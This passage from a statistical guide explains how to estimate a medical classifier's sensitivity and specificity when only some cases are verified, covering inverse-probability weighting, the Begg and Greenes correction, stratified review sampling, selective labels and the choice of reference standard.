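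Reviewers can still use positives found through flags to compare the sensitivities of two classifiers. If a hospital runs an old and a new version on the same scans and reviews every scan that either one flags, it learns how many positives each version detected. Both sensitivities have the same unknown denominator, the total number of positives, which cancels out when one is divided by the other. If the old version found 800 positives and the new one 850, the new version's sensitivity is 1.06 times as high. Sensitivity could have risen from 80% to 85% or from 40% to 42.5%.

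*Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* used this design to compare three screening tests, with a reference standard only for women who had at least one positive result. At an expected prevalence of 0.8%, the study needed more than 25,500 women for a 90% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 60% to 80%. The investigators still reported most results as absolute sensitivities, reasoning that a woman with three negative tests had almost no chance of having the disease. As with the five assessors of head scans, this assumption is less safe if the tests tend to miss the same cases.

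### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

Suppose the hospital with the invented cohort reviews all 5,750 flagged cases and a random 943 of the 94,250 unflagged ones. On average, the reviewers will find two misses. If they pool the reviewed cases, they will calculate a sensitivity of 800/802, or 99.8%, and a specificity of 941/5,891, or 16%. Both figures are badly wrong, because the pooled sample contains every flagged case but only about 1 in 100 of the unflagged ones. This error is called partial verification bias, and it comes from analysing only verified cases when the classifier's output affected which cases were verified.

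The remedy is to count each reviewed case as many times as the number of cases it represents. The formula is known as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, after the statisticians who published it in 1952:

estimated total = sum over reviewed cases of (y / π)

Here y is 1 if the case belongs to the cell of the confusion matrix being estimated and 0 otherwise, and π is the case's probability of selection. A selected case with a probability of 1 in 100 counts as 100 cases. If the sampling were repeated many times, that case would be selected 1% of the time, so on average it would count once. The estimated totals are therefore correct on average, provided that every case had some chance of selection.

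| | Reviewed | Positives found | Weight | Estimated positives | Estimated negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,750 | 800 | 1 | 800 | 4,950 |
| Unflagged | 943 | 2 | 99.95 | 200 | 94,050 |

The weighted totals give a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The same weighting method corrects the predictive values when cases are sampled by true status. If the hospital had sampled 200 cases with the condition and 200 without it, each case with the condition would count 5 times and each case without it 495 times, and the PPV would be the correct 13.9%.

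*Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* applied such weights to data from six sites in sub-Saharan Africa, where the sampling had deliberately under-represented people with negative results. Each participant's weight was the total number of clients at the site with a similar result, divided by the number of those clients in the study.

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, measured how much the weights matter. They studied algorithms that search electronic health records (EHRs) for patients with a given condition, which pose the same statistical problem as a diagnostic classifier. They simulated cohorts of 3,000 patients in 162 scenarios that varied the prevalence (5%, 10% or 20%), the algorithm's accuracy, how concentrated the misses were among high-risk patients, and the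 number of charts reviewed. They ran each scenario 2,000 times. Reviewers checked every flagged patient and a random sample of the others.

Without weights, estimated sensitivity was too high by 12.9 percentage points on average and estimated specificity was too low by 38.1 points. Weighting reduced the average error to about half a point for sensitivity and a negligible amount for specificity. The PPV needed no correction because the reviewers had checked all the flagged patients.

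Unweighted estimates can also err in the opposite direction. In one simulation in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data* (2023), the true sensitivity averaged 47.7%, the unweighted estimate 42.6% and the weighted estimate 47.8%. The unweighted specificity was too high. The bias depends on which cases the sample over-represents, so a reader cannot correct an unweighted estimate without knowing how the investigators drew the sample.

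The weights also depend on an accurate record of how cases were selected. In further simulations, Tang and colleagues made patients with the condition slightly more likely to be reviewed than others in the same risk group (odds ratio 1.2) without adjusting the weights, and the estimates of sensitivity became too low. Something similar could happen if reviewers swapped a dull chart for a more interesting one.

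### How uncertain the weighted estimate is

Weighting removes the bias but cannot make up for the small number of misses. In the example, the estimate of 200 misses rests on two cases. Tang and colleagues give the variance of the estimated number of misses, for a random sample of m unflagged cases out of N, a proportion p of which turn out to be misses:

variance = N² × (1 − m/N) × p(1 − p) / (m − 1)

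The term (1 − m/N) shrinks the variance as the review approaches the whole unflagged group, and at that point no sampling error remains. The standard error of the number of misses is the square root of this variance. When the reviewers have checked every flagged case, the standard error of sensitivity follows from it:

standard error of sensitivity = TP / (TP + estimated misses)² × standard error of misses

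For the invented cohort, the standard error is 141 misses, which translates into 11.2 percentage points of sensitivity. There are several ways to turn this result into a 95% interval, and with only two misses they disagree:

| Method | Interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors | 58% to 102% |
| The same on the log-odds scale | 50% to 94% |
| Exact binomial | 53% to 97% |

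The simplest method gives an upper limit above 100%. Tang and colleagues calculate the interval on the log-odds scale, which keeps both limits between 0% and 100%. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true sensitivity about 96% of the time on average. When there are only a handful of misses, the exact interval is safer because it does not depend on an approximation.

Evaluating a document search poses almost the same problem. A lawyer who searches millions of documents wants to know what share of the relevant ones the search retrieved. This share is called recall, and it is calculated in the same way as sensitivity. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares nine ways of calculating a 95% interval for recall. In simulations modelled on legal searches, where relevant documents were rare, intervals from the usual normal approximation contained the true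 recall only 86% of the time on average. Webber recommends a Bayesian method, whose intervals contained it 95% of the time. This method draws many plausible values for the number of relevant documents in the retrieved and unretrieved groups, calculates recall for each draw, and takes the middle 95% of the results.

A small sample also limits the values the estimate can take. With 943 unflagged reviews, one miss gives an estimated sensitivity of 89%, two give 80% and three give 73%. A hospital that reports a drop from 89% to 73% between two quarters may have found one miss in the first and three in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

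The sensitivity estimates are also slightly too high on average. The estimated number of misses is unbiased, but sensitivity is a ratio, and underestimating the misses raises it by more than overestimating them by the same amount lowers it. In the invented cohort, the average estimate would be 81.5% instead of 80%. The bias can be much larger. In one of Webber's examples, assessors checked 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, and the recall estimates averaged 31% against a true value of 25%.

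### When the reviewers find no misses

Suppose the hospital reviews 1,000 unflagged cases and finds no misses. The estimated sensitivity is 100%, and the variance formula gives a standard error of zero. Neither figure is believable, because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged cases would contain none of the 200 actual misses about 12% of the time.

The hospital can still set a lower limit on sensitivity by working out how many misses there could be before a sample with none became very unlikely. If there were 281 misses among the 94,250 unflagged cases, the chance that a sample of 1,000 would contain none is 5%. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that there are at most about 281 misses and that sensitivity is at least 800/1,081, or 74%. Tang and colleagues use a stricter cutoff of 2.5%, as is usual for each end of a two-sided interval, which would lower the limit to about 70%.

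Ruling out a sensitivity below 90% would take about 3,100 reviews of unflagged cases with no misses. As Webber points out, anyone who reports only the point estimate has a perverse incentive to review fewer cases, because a small sample is more likely to contain no misses and give an estimate of 100%. Reporting the lower limit as well removes this incentive, because the limit falls as the sample shrinks.

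### How many unflagged cases to review

If the flagged cases have all been reviewed, the number of unflagged reviews needed is approximately:

m = 1.96² × [sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)]² × (1 − p) / (p × margin²)

where p is the expected proportion of misses among unflagged cases. After an adjustment for the finite size of the cohort, this gives:

| Margin of error for sensitivity | Unflagged cases to review | Misses expected |
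|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1,140 | 2 |
| 10 points | 4,400 | 9 |
| 5 points | 15,500 | 33 |

The top row is only a rough guide, because the approximation is poor with two misses.

The formula requires guesses at the sensitivity and the miss rate, which the review is meant to estimate. Tang and colleagues suggest adding up the classifier's predicted probabilities for the unflagged cases to get the expected number of misses. This requires calibrated scores, which many classifiers don't produce. But a moderate error is tolerable. If the scores implied 100 misses instead of 200, the hospital would plan about 3,400 reviews and get a margin of about 11 points instead of 10.

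Investigators can also review cases in waves and stop once the estimate is precise enough. Wang, Hahn and colleagues used this approach to validate an algorithm that identifies intentional self-harm from insurance claims. Investigators who check the confidence interval after every wave need a wider one than usual, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. *Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling for Efficient Chart Validation* (Hahn, Schneeweiss and Wang, 2026) describes confidence bands that remain valid however often investigators check.

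Reviewing every flagged case is an inefficient way to measure sensitivity unless doctors would check those cases anyway. Reviewing all the flagged cases plus 943 unflagged ones takes 6,693 reviews and gives an interval for sensitivity of 53% to 97%. A simple random sample would take 6,146 reviews, and its interval would be narrower, roughly 70% to 90%, because the sample would contain about 12 misses instead of two.

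Webber found that drawing about 20% of the reviews from the retrieved group and 80% from the unretrieved group gave close to the narrowest intervals for recall across a range of searches. For the invented cohort, the best split is closer to 10:90, but even that reduces the variance by only about 7% compared with a simple random sample of the same size. Webber warns that a 20:80 split makes it harder to estimate the equivalent of PPV. This is a minor problem with 6,146 reviews, because the 1,229 flagged cases among them would still be enough to estimate the PPV to within 2 points.

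Risk to patients, as well as cost, can limit how many unflagged cases a hospital reviews. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* recommends a random sample of patients with negative results, large enough to include an adequate number of misses, but acknowledges that some of these patients would suffer complications from unnecessary procedures. A hospital whose reference standard is invasive may have to accept a wide interval around its estimate.

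### Using the score to find misses

The log usually contains a score for every case, and misses tend to have scores just below the threshold. Investigators can therefore divide the unflagged cases into score bands, called strata, and review a larger share of the cases in bands where misses are likely. Suppose that, in the invented cohort, the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases contain 150 of the 200 misses, and the other 84,250 contain the remaining 50.

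Neyman allocation is the rule that minimises the variance of the estimated total for a given number of reviews. It makes the number of reviews in each stratum proportional to:

stratum size × √[miss rate × (1 − miss rate)]

The square root is the standard deviation within the stratum, so a stratum gets more reviews if it is large or if its cases are hard to predict. For a rare condition, the strata with hard-to-predict cases are usually those with more misses.

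| | High-scoring stratum | Low-scoring stratum |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged cases | 10,000 | 84,250 |
| Misses | 150 | 50 |
| Reviews in proportion to size | 100 | 843 |
| Reviews under Neyman allocation | 351 | 592 |
| Weight under Neyman allocation | 28.5 | 142.3 |

With Neyman allocation, the 943 reviews would find between five and six misses on average instead of two, and the variance would fall by 43%. A simple random sample of the unflagged cases would need about 1,660 reviews to reach the same variance. Dividing the cases into strata but sampling each stratum in proportion to its size would reduce the variance by only 1%, so almost all of the gain comes from reviewing high-scoring cases at a higher rate.

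Because cases in the low-scoring stratum carry a large weight, a single miss there can change the sensitivity estimate substantially. If reviewers found five misses in the high-scoring stratum and none in the low-scoring one, estimated sensitivity would be 85%. One additional miss in the low-scoring stratum would lower it to 74%. If reviewers stopped sampling low-scoring cases altogether, misses among them would have no chance of selection, and no weight could account for them. These misses may include the classifier's worst errors, those made with high confidence.

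Neyman allocation also requires the miss rate in each stratum, which nobody knows before the review. Tang and colleagues tested a procedure that first estimates the miss rate in each of five strata from a pilot, a simple random sample of unflagged patients. If the pilot estimates imply that simple random sampling would have more than 1.1 times the variance of Neyman allocation, the procedure uses Neyman allocation for the remaining reviews. Otherwise, it continues with simple random sampling. In the simulations, the procedure reduced the typical error by about 4% when misses were strongly concentrated in high-risk strata, and made little difference when they were not.

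They then tried it on real data from Duke University's health system, using an algorithm that detects the return of breast cancer from diagnosis codes, procedures and other records. The team had reviewed the charts of all 3,336 patients, so they knew the algorithm's true sensitivity among patients with enough follow-up. They drew 500 samples for each of three follow-up periods and compared the estimates with the true values. Each sample included all the flagged patients and between 125 and 175 unflagged ones, including the 75 in the pilot.

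| Follow-up | True sensitivity | Typical error, random sampling | Typical error, adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 63.0% | 13.6 points | 13.7 points |
| 4 years | 64.7% | 11.1 points | 10.8 points |
| 5 years | 67.9% | 8.0 points | 8.2 points |

The typical error here is the root mean squared error. Adaptive sampling was slightly better at four years and slightly worse at three and five. Little improvement was possible, because the variance of simple random sampling would have been only 1.08 to 1.24 times that of Neyman allocation based on perfect knowledge of the miss rates.

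The pilot was also too small to identify the right strata. At three years, 75 unflagged charts would contain about one miss on average. Tang and colleagues add half a miss to each stratum's count so that a stratum with no misses still receives reviews. But with 15 pilot charts per stratum, a stratum with one miss would receive about 1.7 times as many later reviews as a stratum with none, and which stratum had the miss would be largely luck.

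Hahn and colleagues also found that simple random sampling often performed about as well as Neyman allocation. Their simulations estimated PPV, which does not depend on finding rare misses, so the result is weaker evidence about sensitivity. Hahn and colleagues suggest a minimum number of reviews for every stratum, because a stratum whose early reviews all agree can otherwise have its allocation cut to zero and never be sampled again.

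Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring, because estimating the variances would take many labels. They instead make the number of reviews in each stratum proportional to its size, favour cases within each stratum whose scores suggest an error, and weight the results to correct for this. With 100 labels on a handwritten digit dataset, the mean squared error of simple random sampling was about nine times that of their method. With 50 labels on a breast cancer dataset, the ratio was 1.65. On some datasets, favouring likely errors without using strata worked better.

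These gains may not carry over to sensitivity, because the experiments estimated the overall error rate. Of the invented classifier's 5,150 errors, 4,950 are false alarms, so a sampling plan for estimating the overall error rate would direct much of the review to flagged cases. To estimate sensitivity, reviewers need to concentrate on the unflagged cases most likely to be misses.

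## Correcting for cases that routine care chose to verify

A hospital without a review sample still knows the true status of some patients, because doctors order biopsies, scans and blood tests while treating them. These results cost nothing extra. But the doctors chose whom to test, so nobody knows how likely each patient was to be tested, and without those probabilities the hospital cannot calculate the weights that would correct a planned sample.

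### Patients who never have the reference test

Partial verification means that only some patients undergo the reference standard. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) give several reasons for it in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. When a PET scan shows a possible spread of cancer, a doctor can biopsy the bright spot, but a clean scan shows no site to biopsy. Angiography for lung clots is too risky to justify in low-risk patients. In a study of prostate screening, 54 of the 145 men who were due a biopsy never had one, for unknown reasons.

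Machine-learning researchers call outcomes that exist only because of an earlier human decision "selective labels", a term from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Such labels are common in medical AI. Pathologists usually examine only the thyroid nodules that surgeons remove, so the published accuracy of AI on such nodules is likely to be optimistic, according to *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviewed 13 studies, and only seven looked up the women with negative screens in a cancer registry.

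Suppose that doctors verify all 5,750 flagged cases in the invented cohort. They also verify 2,000 unflagged patients who have symptoms, and find the condition in 20. The verified cases alone give a sensitivity of 800/820, or 97.6%, and a specificity of 1,980/6,930, or 28.6%. The true figures are 80% and 95%, because the 92,250 patients whom nobody tested include another 180 with the condition and 92,070 without it.

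Some datasets hide this gap by recording untested patients as negative. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes this practice as frequent. In the invented cohort, it would leave sensitivity at 97.6% but raise specificity to 95.0%, removing the most obvious warning sign.

Chang and colleagues focus mainly on groups of patients whom doctors test at different rates. For example, a classifier might correctly flag 400 patients with the disease and miss 100 in each of two groups. If doctors find 50 of the missed patients in one group and 10 in the other, sensitivity appears to be 89% in the well-tested group and 98% in the less-tested one, although it is actually 80% in both.

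### Different reference tests for different patients

Doctors may also use a substitute when the preferred test is too invasive or expensive. Differential verification bias is the error from treating the two tests' results as interchangeable. If the hospital applied a gold standard to every flagged case but only waited to see which unflagged patients fell ill, and this follow-up revealed half of the 200 misses, sensitivity would appear to be 800/900, or 89%.

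de Groot and colleagues discuss a study of whether patients who can straighten an injured elbow can safely go without an X-ray. Patients who could not straighten it had an X-ray, while those who could were due a telephone call after 7 to 10 days. However, 181 patients in the second group had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to estimate accuracy against X-rays alone, the negative predictive value fell below the desired 97%. This correction has a weakness of its own, since staff may have X-rayed the elbows that worried them most.

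The more exact reference test is not always the more relevant one. A microscope can reveal a few inflamed cells in an appendix, but follow-up shows whether the patient recovers without surgery. De Groot and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference test.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction for partial verification in 1983. It starts from Bayes' rule, which expresses sensitivity in terms of how common the condition is among flagged and unflagged cases:

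sensitivity = P(flagged) × P(condition | flagged) / [P(flagged) × P(condition | flagged) + P(unflagged) × P(condition | unflagged)]

The vertical bar means "among". The log supplies P(flagged) and P(unflagged), because every case has an output. The other two probabilities require the true status of every case, so Begg and Greenes replaced them with the shares found among the verified cases:

P(condition | flagged) ≈ P(condition | flagged and verified)

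P(condition | unflagged) ≈ P(condition | unflagged and verified)

Multiplying each share by the number of flagged or unflagged cases gives the estimated counts for the confusion matrix.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have an imaging test for cancer. Most of those with abnormal images have a biopsy, but only one in ten of the others does.

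| Image | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated with cancer | Estimated without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 | 350 |

Among the biopsied patients alone, sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and specificity is 35/60, or 58%. The correction lowers sensitivity to 66.7/116.7, or 57%, and raises specificity to 350/383.3, or 91%.

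The arithmetic is the same as in a planned sample, with a weight of 1.33 for an abnormal image and 10 for a normal one, but the weights come from the proportion of patients in each group who happened to have a biopsy.

Corrections this large also occur in practice. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) reports an example from diaphanography, a breast examination that shines light through the tissue. Only 88 of the 900 patients in the study had a biopsy, and the correction reduced sensitivity from 79% to 29% (95% interval 13% to 45%). Like any weighted estimate, the corrected sensitivity is unstable when there are few misses. A cervical screening study that found no misses reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, and one miss would have reduced it to 70%.

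### What "missing at random" means

The correction is valid only if the verified cases in each row of the matrix are representative of that row. Statisticians distinguish three situations:

- **Missing completely at random.** Verification is unrelated to anything about the patient, so the verified cases alone give correct estimates.
- **Missing at random.** Verification depends on recorded facts, such as the classifier's output. Among patients with the same recorded facts, it is unrelated to true status.
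- **Missing not at random.** Verification is related to true status even among patients whose records are identical, usually because doctors acted on something that nobody recorded.

"Missing at random" is a confusing name, since the doctors may be choosing very deliberately. It means that:

P(verified | output, recorded facts, true status) = P(verified | output, recorded facts)

The basic Begg and Greenes correction assumes that, of the recorded facts, only the classifier's output affected which cases were verified. If doctors also considered age when choosing cases, for example, even the predictive values could be wrong.

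Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, applied these distinctions to clinical machine learning. They simulated a classifier with a true sensitivity of 75% and varied which patients had labels. Sensitivity appeared to be 63% when cases close to the threshold were more likely to be labeled, and 85% when clear-cut cases were. Weighting by the known chance of being labeled brought the average estimate back to 75% in both simulations.

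When the chance of a label depended only on true status, sensitivity and specificity needed no correction, just as a list of positives compiled without regard to the flag gives the correct sensitivity. Data missing not at random therefore do not always bias sensitivity. But the PPV, which was really 75%, appeared to be 61% when negatives were more likely to have labels and 86% when positives were. Corbin and colleagues also simulated alerts that discourage unnecessary blood tests. Such alerts can make a working classifier appear to have deteriorated.

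### Using the other facts in the record

If doctors chose which cases to verify based on age, symptoms and the classifier's output, and the hospital recorded all three, the correction can account for them in two main ways.

One approach is to model how doctors chose which patients to verify. Analysts use logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate each patient's probability of verification from the recorded facts. They then weight each verified patient by the inverse of that estimated probability, as they would in a planned sample, where the probability is known.

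In multiple imputation, analysts use the verified patients to estimate how the probability of the condition depends on the recorded facts, then use those probabilities to randomly draw a status for each unverified patient. They repeat the draws many times, calculate sensitivity in each completed dataset and average the results. The confidence interval has to include the variation between datasets, which reflects the uncertainty added by the missing diagnoses.

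*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies several correction methods to data from a heart scan for narrowed arteries. All 2,688 patients had the scan, but only 471 had angiography, the invasive reference standard.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Verified patients only | 97.5% | 14.4% |
| Begg and Greenes | 81.9% | 59.2% |
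| Begg and Greenes, with age | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| Multiple imputation | 80.3% | 58.7% |
| Multiple imputation, with age | 81.8% | 58.6% |

The four corrected figures are close to one another, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because they all depend on the missing-at-random assumption and on the same five misses. The interval for the basic correction runs from 68% to 93%.

Imputation can also underestimate sensitivity when the condition is rare. In simulations with 200 patients, a prevalence of 10% and a true sensitivity of 90%, Arifin and Yusof found that imputation gave an average sensitivity of 78% to 80%, compared with 83% to 84% for Begg and Greenes. (Even complete data gave only 87%, because the simulation discarded datasets with an empty cell.) With 1,000 patients, imputation was only about one point too low. The estimate also depends on the imputation model. *Adjusting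 for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* reports that, in a prostate screening study, one version of imputation assigned no significant cancers to the unverified men and so left the sensitivity estimate unchanged.

Analysts can combine a model of which cases were verified with a model of which cases have the condition. The resulting "doubly robust" estimate is approximately correct in large samples if either model is right. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) recommends this approach for tests with a continuous score. The approach cannot correct for a factor missing from the data that influenced which cases doctors verified and is related to the condition.

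### When doctors know something the log does not record

In the invented cohort, doctors verified the 2,000 unflagged patients because they had symptoms. Suppose the log does not record symptoms. The condition was present in 20 of these patients, or 1%, so the Begg and Greenes correction assigns 1% of all 94,250 unflagged patients to the missed group:

estimated misses = 94,250 × 20/2,000 = 942.5

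estimated sensitivity = 800 / (800 + 942.5) = 45.9%

The true number of misses is 200. The correction greatly overestimates it because patients with symptoms were about five times as likely to have the condition as the other unflagged patients. The corrected sensitivity is 34 points below the true value of 80%, a larger error than that of the uncorrected 97.6%, which is 18 points too high.

A published example may have the same fault. Alonzo describes a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had an ultrasound scan of the heart under stress. Doctors sent 50 of the 80 patients with positive scans for angiography, but only 28 of the 407 with negative scans. Fifteen of those 28 had coronary artery disease. The correction reduces the estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24% because it assumes that more than half of the other 379 patients with negative scans had the disease. It seems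 more likely that the doctors chose the 28 because something else about them was worrying.

Recording symptoms would not be enough to correct the estimate for the invented cohort. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two conditions for a single estimate. Labels must be missing at random, and every kind of case must have some chance of a label, which is called "overlap". No unflagged patient without symptoms was tested, so that group has no results to weight or to build a model from.

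### Electrocardiogram models and untested patients

Selective testing can even reverse the relationship between a classifier's score and the risk of disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms show clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, but others, such as unstable angina, can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterisation, passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries.

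A patient with a normal ECG is unlikely to have a catheterisation unless there is another cause for concern, such as severe symptoms or an abnormal blood test. Catheterised patients with normal ECGs are therefore often ill, and a model trained only on catheterised patients can learn that a normal ECG is a sign of illness.

Schubert and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation in which 70% of the disease was undetectable from the ECG. Doctors could see an additional clinical sign that usually accompanied the undetectable disease. With the strongest selection, the settings imply these risks:

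| ECG | Risk among all patients | Risk among tested patients | Risk among untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least abnormal | 35% | 75% | 14% |
| Most abnormal | 56% | 56% | 56% |

Among tested patients, those with the least abnormal ECGs have the higher risk, although the opposite is true of patients in general. A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly had an area under the curve of 0.38 among untested patients, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so it tended to rank sick patients below healthy ones. Weighting the training data by a probability of testing estimated from the ECG alone made no difference. Weights that also used the additional sign raised the area to 0.64, but a hospital could calculate them only if it had recorded that sign.

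The researchers then trained three ECG models on real patients who had been catheterised after visiting an emergency department. The models predicted who would receive a stent or bypass within 10 days, with areas under the curve of 0.74 to 0.77. For 65,854 visits without catheterisation or a stress test, they had no such label, so they used major adverse cardiovascular events within 30 days as a proxy. For these visits, the areas under the curve fell to between 0.38 and 0.48.

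The type of disease seems to matter, judging by models trained on a separate group of Chinese patients who all had angiography. Among the untested American patients, the models trained to detect three types of heart attack had areas under the ROC curve of 0.68 to 0.71, while the one trained on unstable angina had 0.31. The event rate was 34% in the tenth of patients with the lowest unstable-angina scores and 6% in the tenth with the highest.

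The proxy makes these results hard to interpret. As Schubert and colleagues acknowledge, a missed coronary syndrome may not lead to an event within 30 days, and an event can have another cause. The three American models were also judged against different outcomes in the two groups, so the fall from about 0.75 to about 0.4 is not purely an effect of selection. When the researchers used adverse events as the outcome in both groups, the unstable-angina model had an area of only 0.40 even among catheterised patients. The simulation shows convincingly that a reversal can happen, but the patient data are weaker evidence of how large it is in practice. The patient data still give a hospital good reason to distrust an accuracy figure that comes only from patients doctors chose to test.

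### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

A hospital can calculate the range of possible values for sensitivity and specificity without making assumptions about the untested patients. In the invented cohort, anywhere from none to all of the 92,250 untested patients could have the condition, so sensitivity lies between 0.9% (800/93,070) and 97.6% (800/820). Kosinski and Barnhart proposed plotting every pair of sensitivity and specificity values compatible with the data. In the chest-pain study, the uncorrected pair falls outside that region, so it cannot be right, no matter which untested patients had the condition.

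A range from 0.9% to 97.6% is honest but not much use. To narrow it, the hospital can perform a sensitivity analysis, which here means recalculating the estimate under different assumptions about the doctors' choices. Zhou's 1993 extension of the Begg and Greenes method uses a ratio, k, which is how many times as likely doctors were to verify an unflagged patient with the condition as one without it. For the invented cohort:

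estimated misses = 20 × 94,250 / (20 + 1,980 × k)

| k | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 943 | 45.9% |
| 2 | 474 | 62.8% |
| 4.75 (the true value) | 200 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 95 | 89.4% |

The Begg and Greenes correction assumes that k is 1, which gives a sensitivity of 45.9%. Doctors are unlikely to be worse than chance at spotting sick patients, so k is probably at least 1. If it is, sensitivity lies between 45.9% and 97.6%, before allowing for sampling error. Clinicians who believed that k was between 2 and 10 could narrow this range to between 63% and 89%. That belief cannot be checked against the data, so the hospital should report it along with the range.

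Instead of asking clinicians how verification depended on true status, analysts can try to estimate this with a statistical model. For the heart scan of 2,688 patients, one such model gave a sensitivity of 71%, about 11 points below the Begg and Greenes figure. That estimate deserves little weight, because Alonzo notes that models of this kind require additional tests or patient characteristics, and this one used neither. Even with more data, the estimate depends heavily on the form of the model.

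Differences in how often doctors test their patients can also help. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) summarises a method by Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses variation between decision-makers to avoid filling in every missing outcome. If some doctors test nearly everyone they see, and patients reach them more or less by chance, those patients provide an almost complete set of labels. Few hospitals are likely to have such doctors when the test is invasive.

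### Adding a small random sample

A more reliable solution is to verify a random sample of the patients whom doctors did not test. Suppose the hospital draws 1,000 of the 92,250 and finds two misses. Each represents 92.25 patients, so there are an estimated 184.5 misses in this group. The 20 that doctors had already found represent only themselves:

estimated sensitivity = 800 / (800 + 20 + 184.5) = 79.6%

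The hospital can make this estimate without knowing why doctors tested anyone. The exact 95% interval is wide, from 54% to 95%, because it is based on only two misses. With 5,000 patients and 10 misses, it would narrow to between 69% and 88%.

*Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design in a Ugandan screening programme for rheumatic heart disease. Nurses examined 11,198 schoolchildren with handheld ultrasound. All 522 children who screened positive had a full heart scan, as did 3,301 who screened negative, chosen at random within age groups. An expert panel read the scans without knowing the nurses' results.

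The scans revealed 98 cases that the nurses had detected and 24 that they had missed. Among the children who had a full scan, sensitivity was 80.3%. Multiple imputation reduced the estimate to 60.0%, with an interval of 46.6% to 73.5%. Simply scaling up the 24 misses would give about 56%. The difference between these two estimates may arise because the imputation also took account of age, sex, weight and school class, and the unscanned children were younger on average.

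In the random sample, 20 of the 24 cases the nurses missed were at the earliest stage and none was advanced. If doctors had chosen which screen-negative children to scan, they might have found mainly those with symptoms and overlooked most of these early cases.

Random selection works only if the selected patients have the reference test. If 1,000 patients are invited and only the 400 with symptoms accept, the verified patients are again unrepresentative. Hospitals can largely avoid this when the reference standard is an expert re-reading of a stored image, because patients do not have to come back. When the reference standard is a biopsy, some patients will refuse, so the hospital should report how many did and repeat the sensitivity analysis for them.

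## Choosing and building the reference standard

After selecting cases to check, a hospital has to choose how to determine whether each patient has the condition. This choice alone can change a classifier's estimated sensitivity by 20 percentage points on the same patients.

### From definitive tests to diagnosis codes

The main options differ in cost, delay and the mistakes they tend to produce. The entries below are typical, though some conditions will be exceptions.

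| Standard | Cost per case | Delay | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive test, such as a biopsy or a better scan | High, sometimes with risk to the patient | Days to weeks | Few errors, mostly missed disease |
| Clinical follow-up | Moderate | Months to years | Misses silent disease; includes disease that began later |
| Registry linkage | Low after the initial set-up | Often a year or more | As for follow-up; also misses patients who moved away |
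| Expert panel | High | Weeks | Misses disease that its material does not show |
| Single reader | Moderate | Days | Usually misses more than a panel |
| Routine report | Low | Hours to days | Misses subtle findings; vague wording can cause errors either way |
| Diagnosis code | Very low | Weeks to months | Misses uncoded disease; includes suspected disease that tests later ruled out |

Investigators can also combine several tests by a fixed rule, which makes a composite standard.

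Follow-up suits conditions that no test can diagnose on the day. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department* dealt with fainting, which has no independent reference standard. The investigators accepted a diagnosis as correct if the treating doctor and a research doctor agreed on it and the one-year follow-up was consistent with it. A committee of three specialists reviewed the other cases. This saved the committee time, but a wrong first diagnosis that nobody challenged would have counted as correct.

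If follow-up is too short, some misses go undetected and the estimated sensitivity is too high. If it is too long, it picks up disease that was absent when the classifier ran. Suppose two years of follow-up in the invented cohort revealed all 200 misses, plus 150 unflagged patients who developed the condition later. Counting those 150 as misses would lower the estimated sensitivity from 80% to about 70%. Registry linkage has the same weakness, because a registry records when doctors diagnosed a cancer, not when it first appeared.

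A single reader can be better informed than a panel. The radiologist in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* used CT scans, laboratory results and the patient's history as well as the X-ray. A panel of any size that saw only the X-ray would have had less information.

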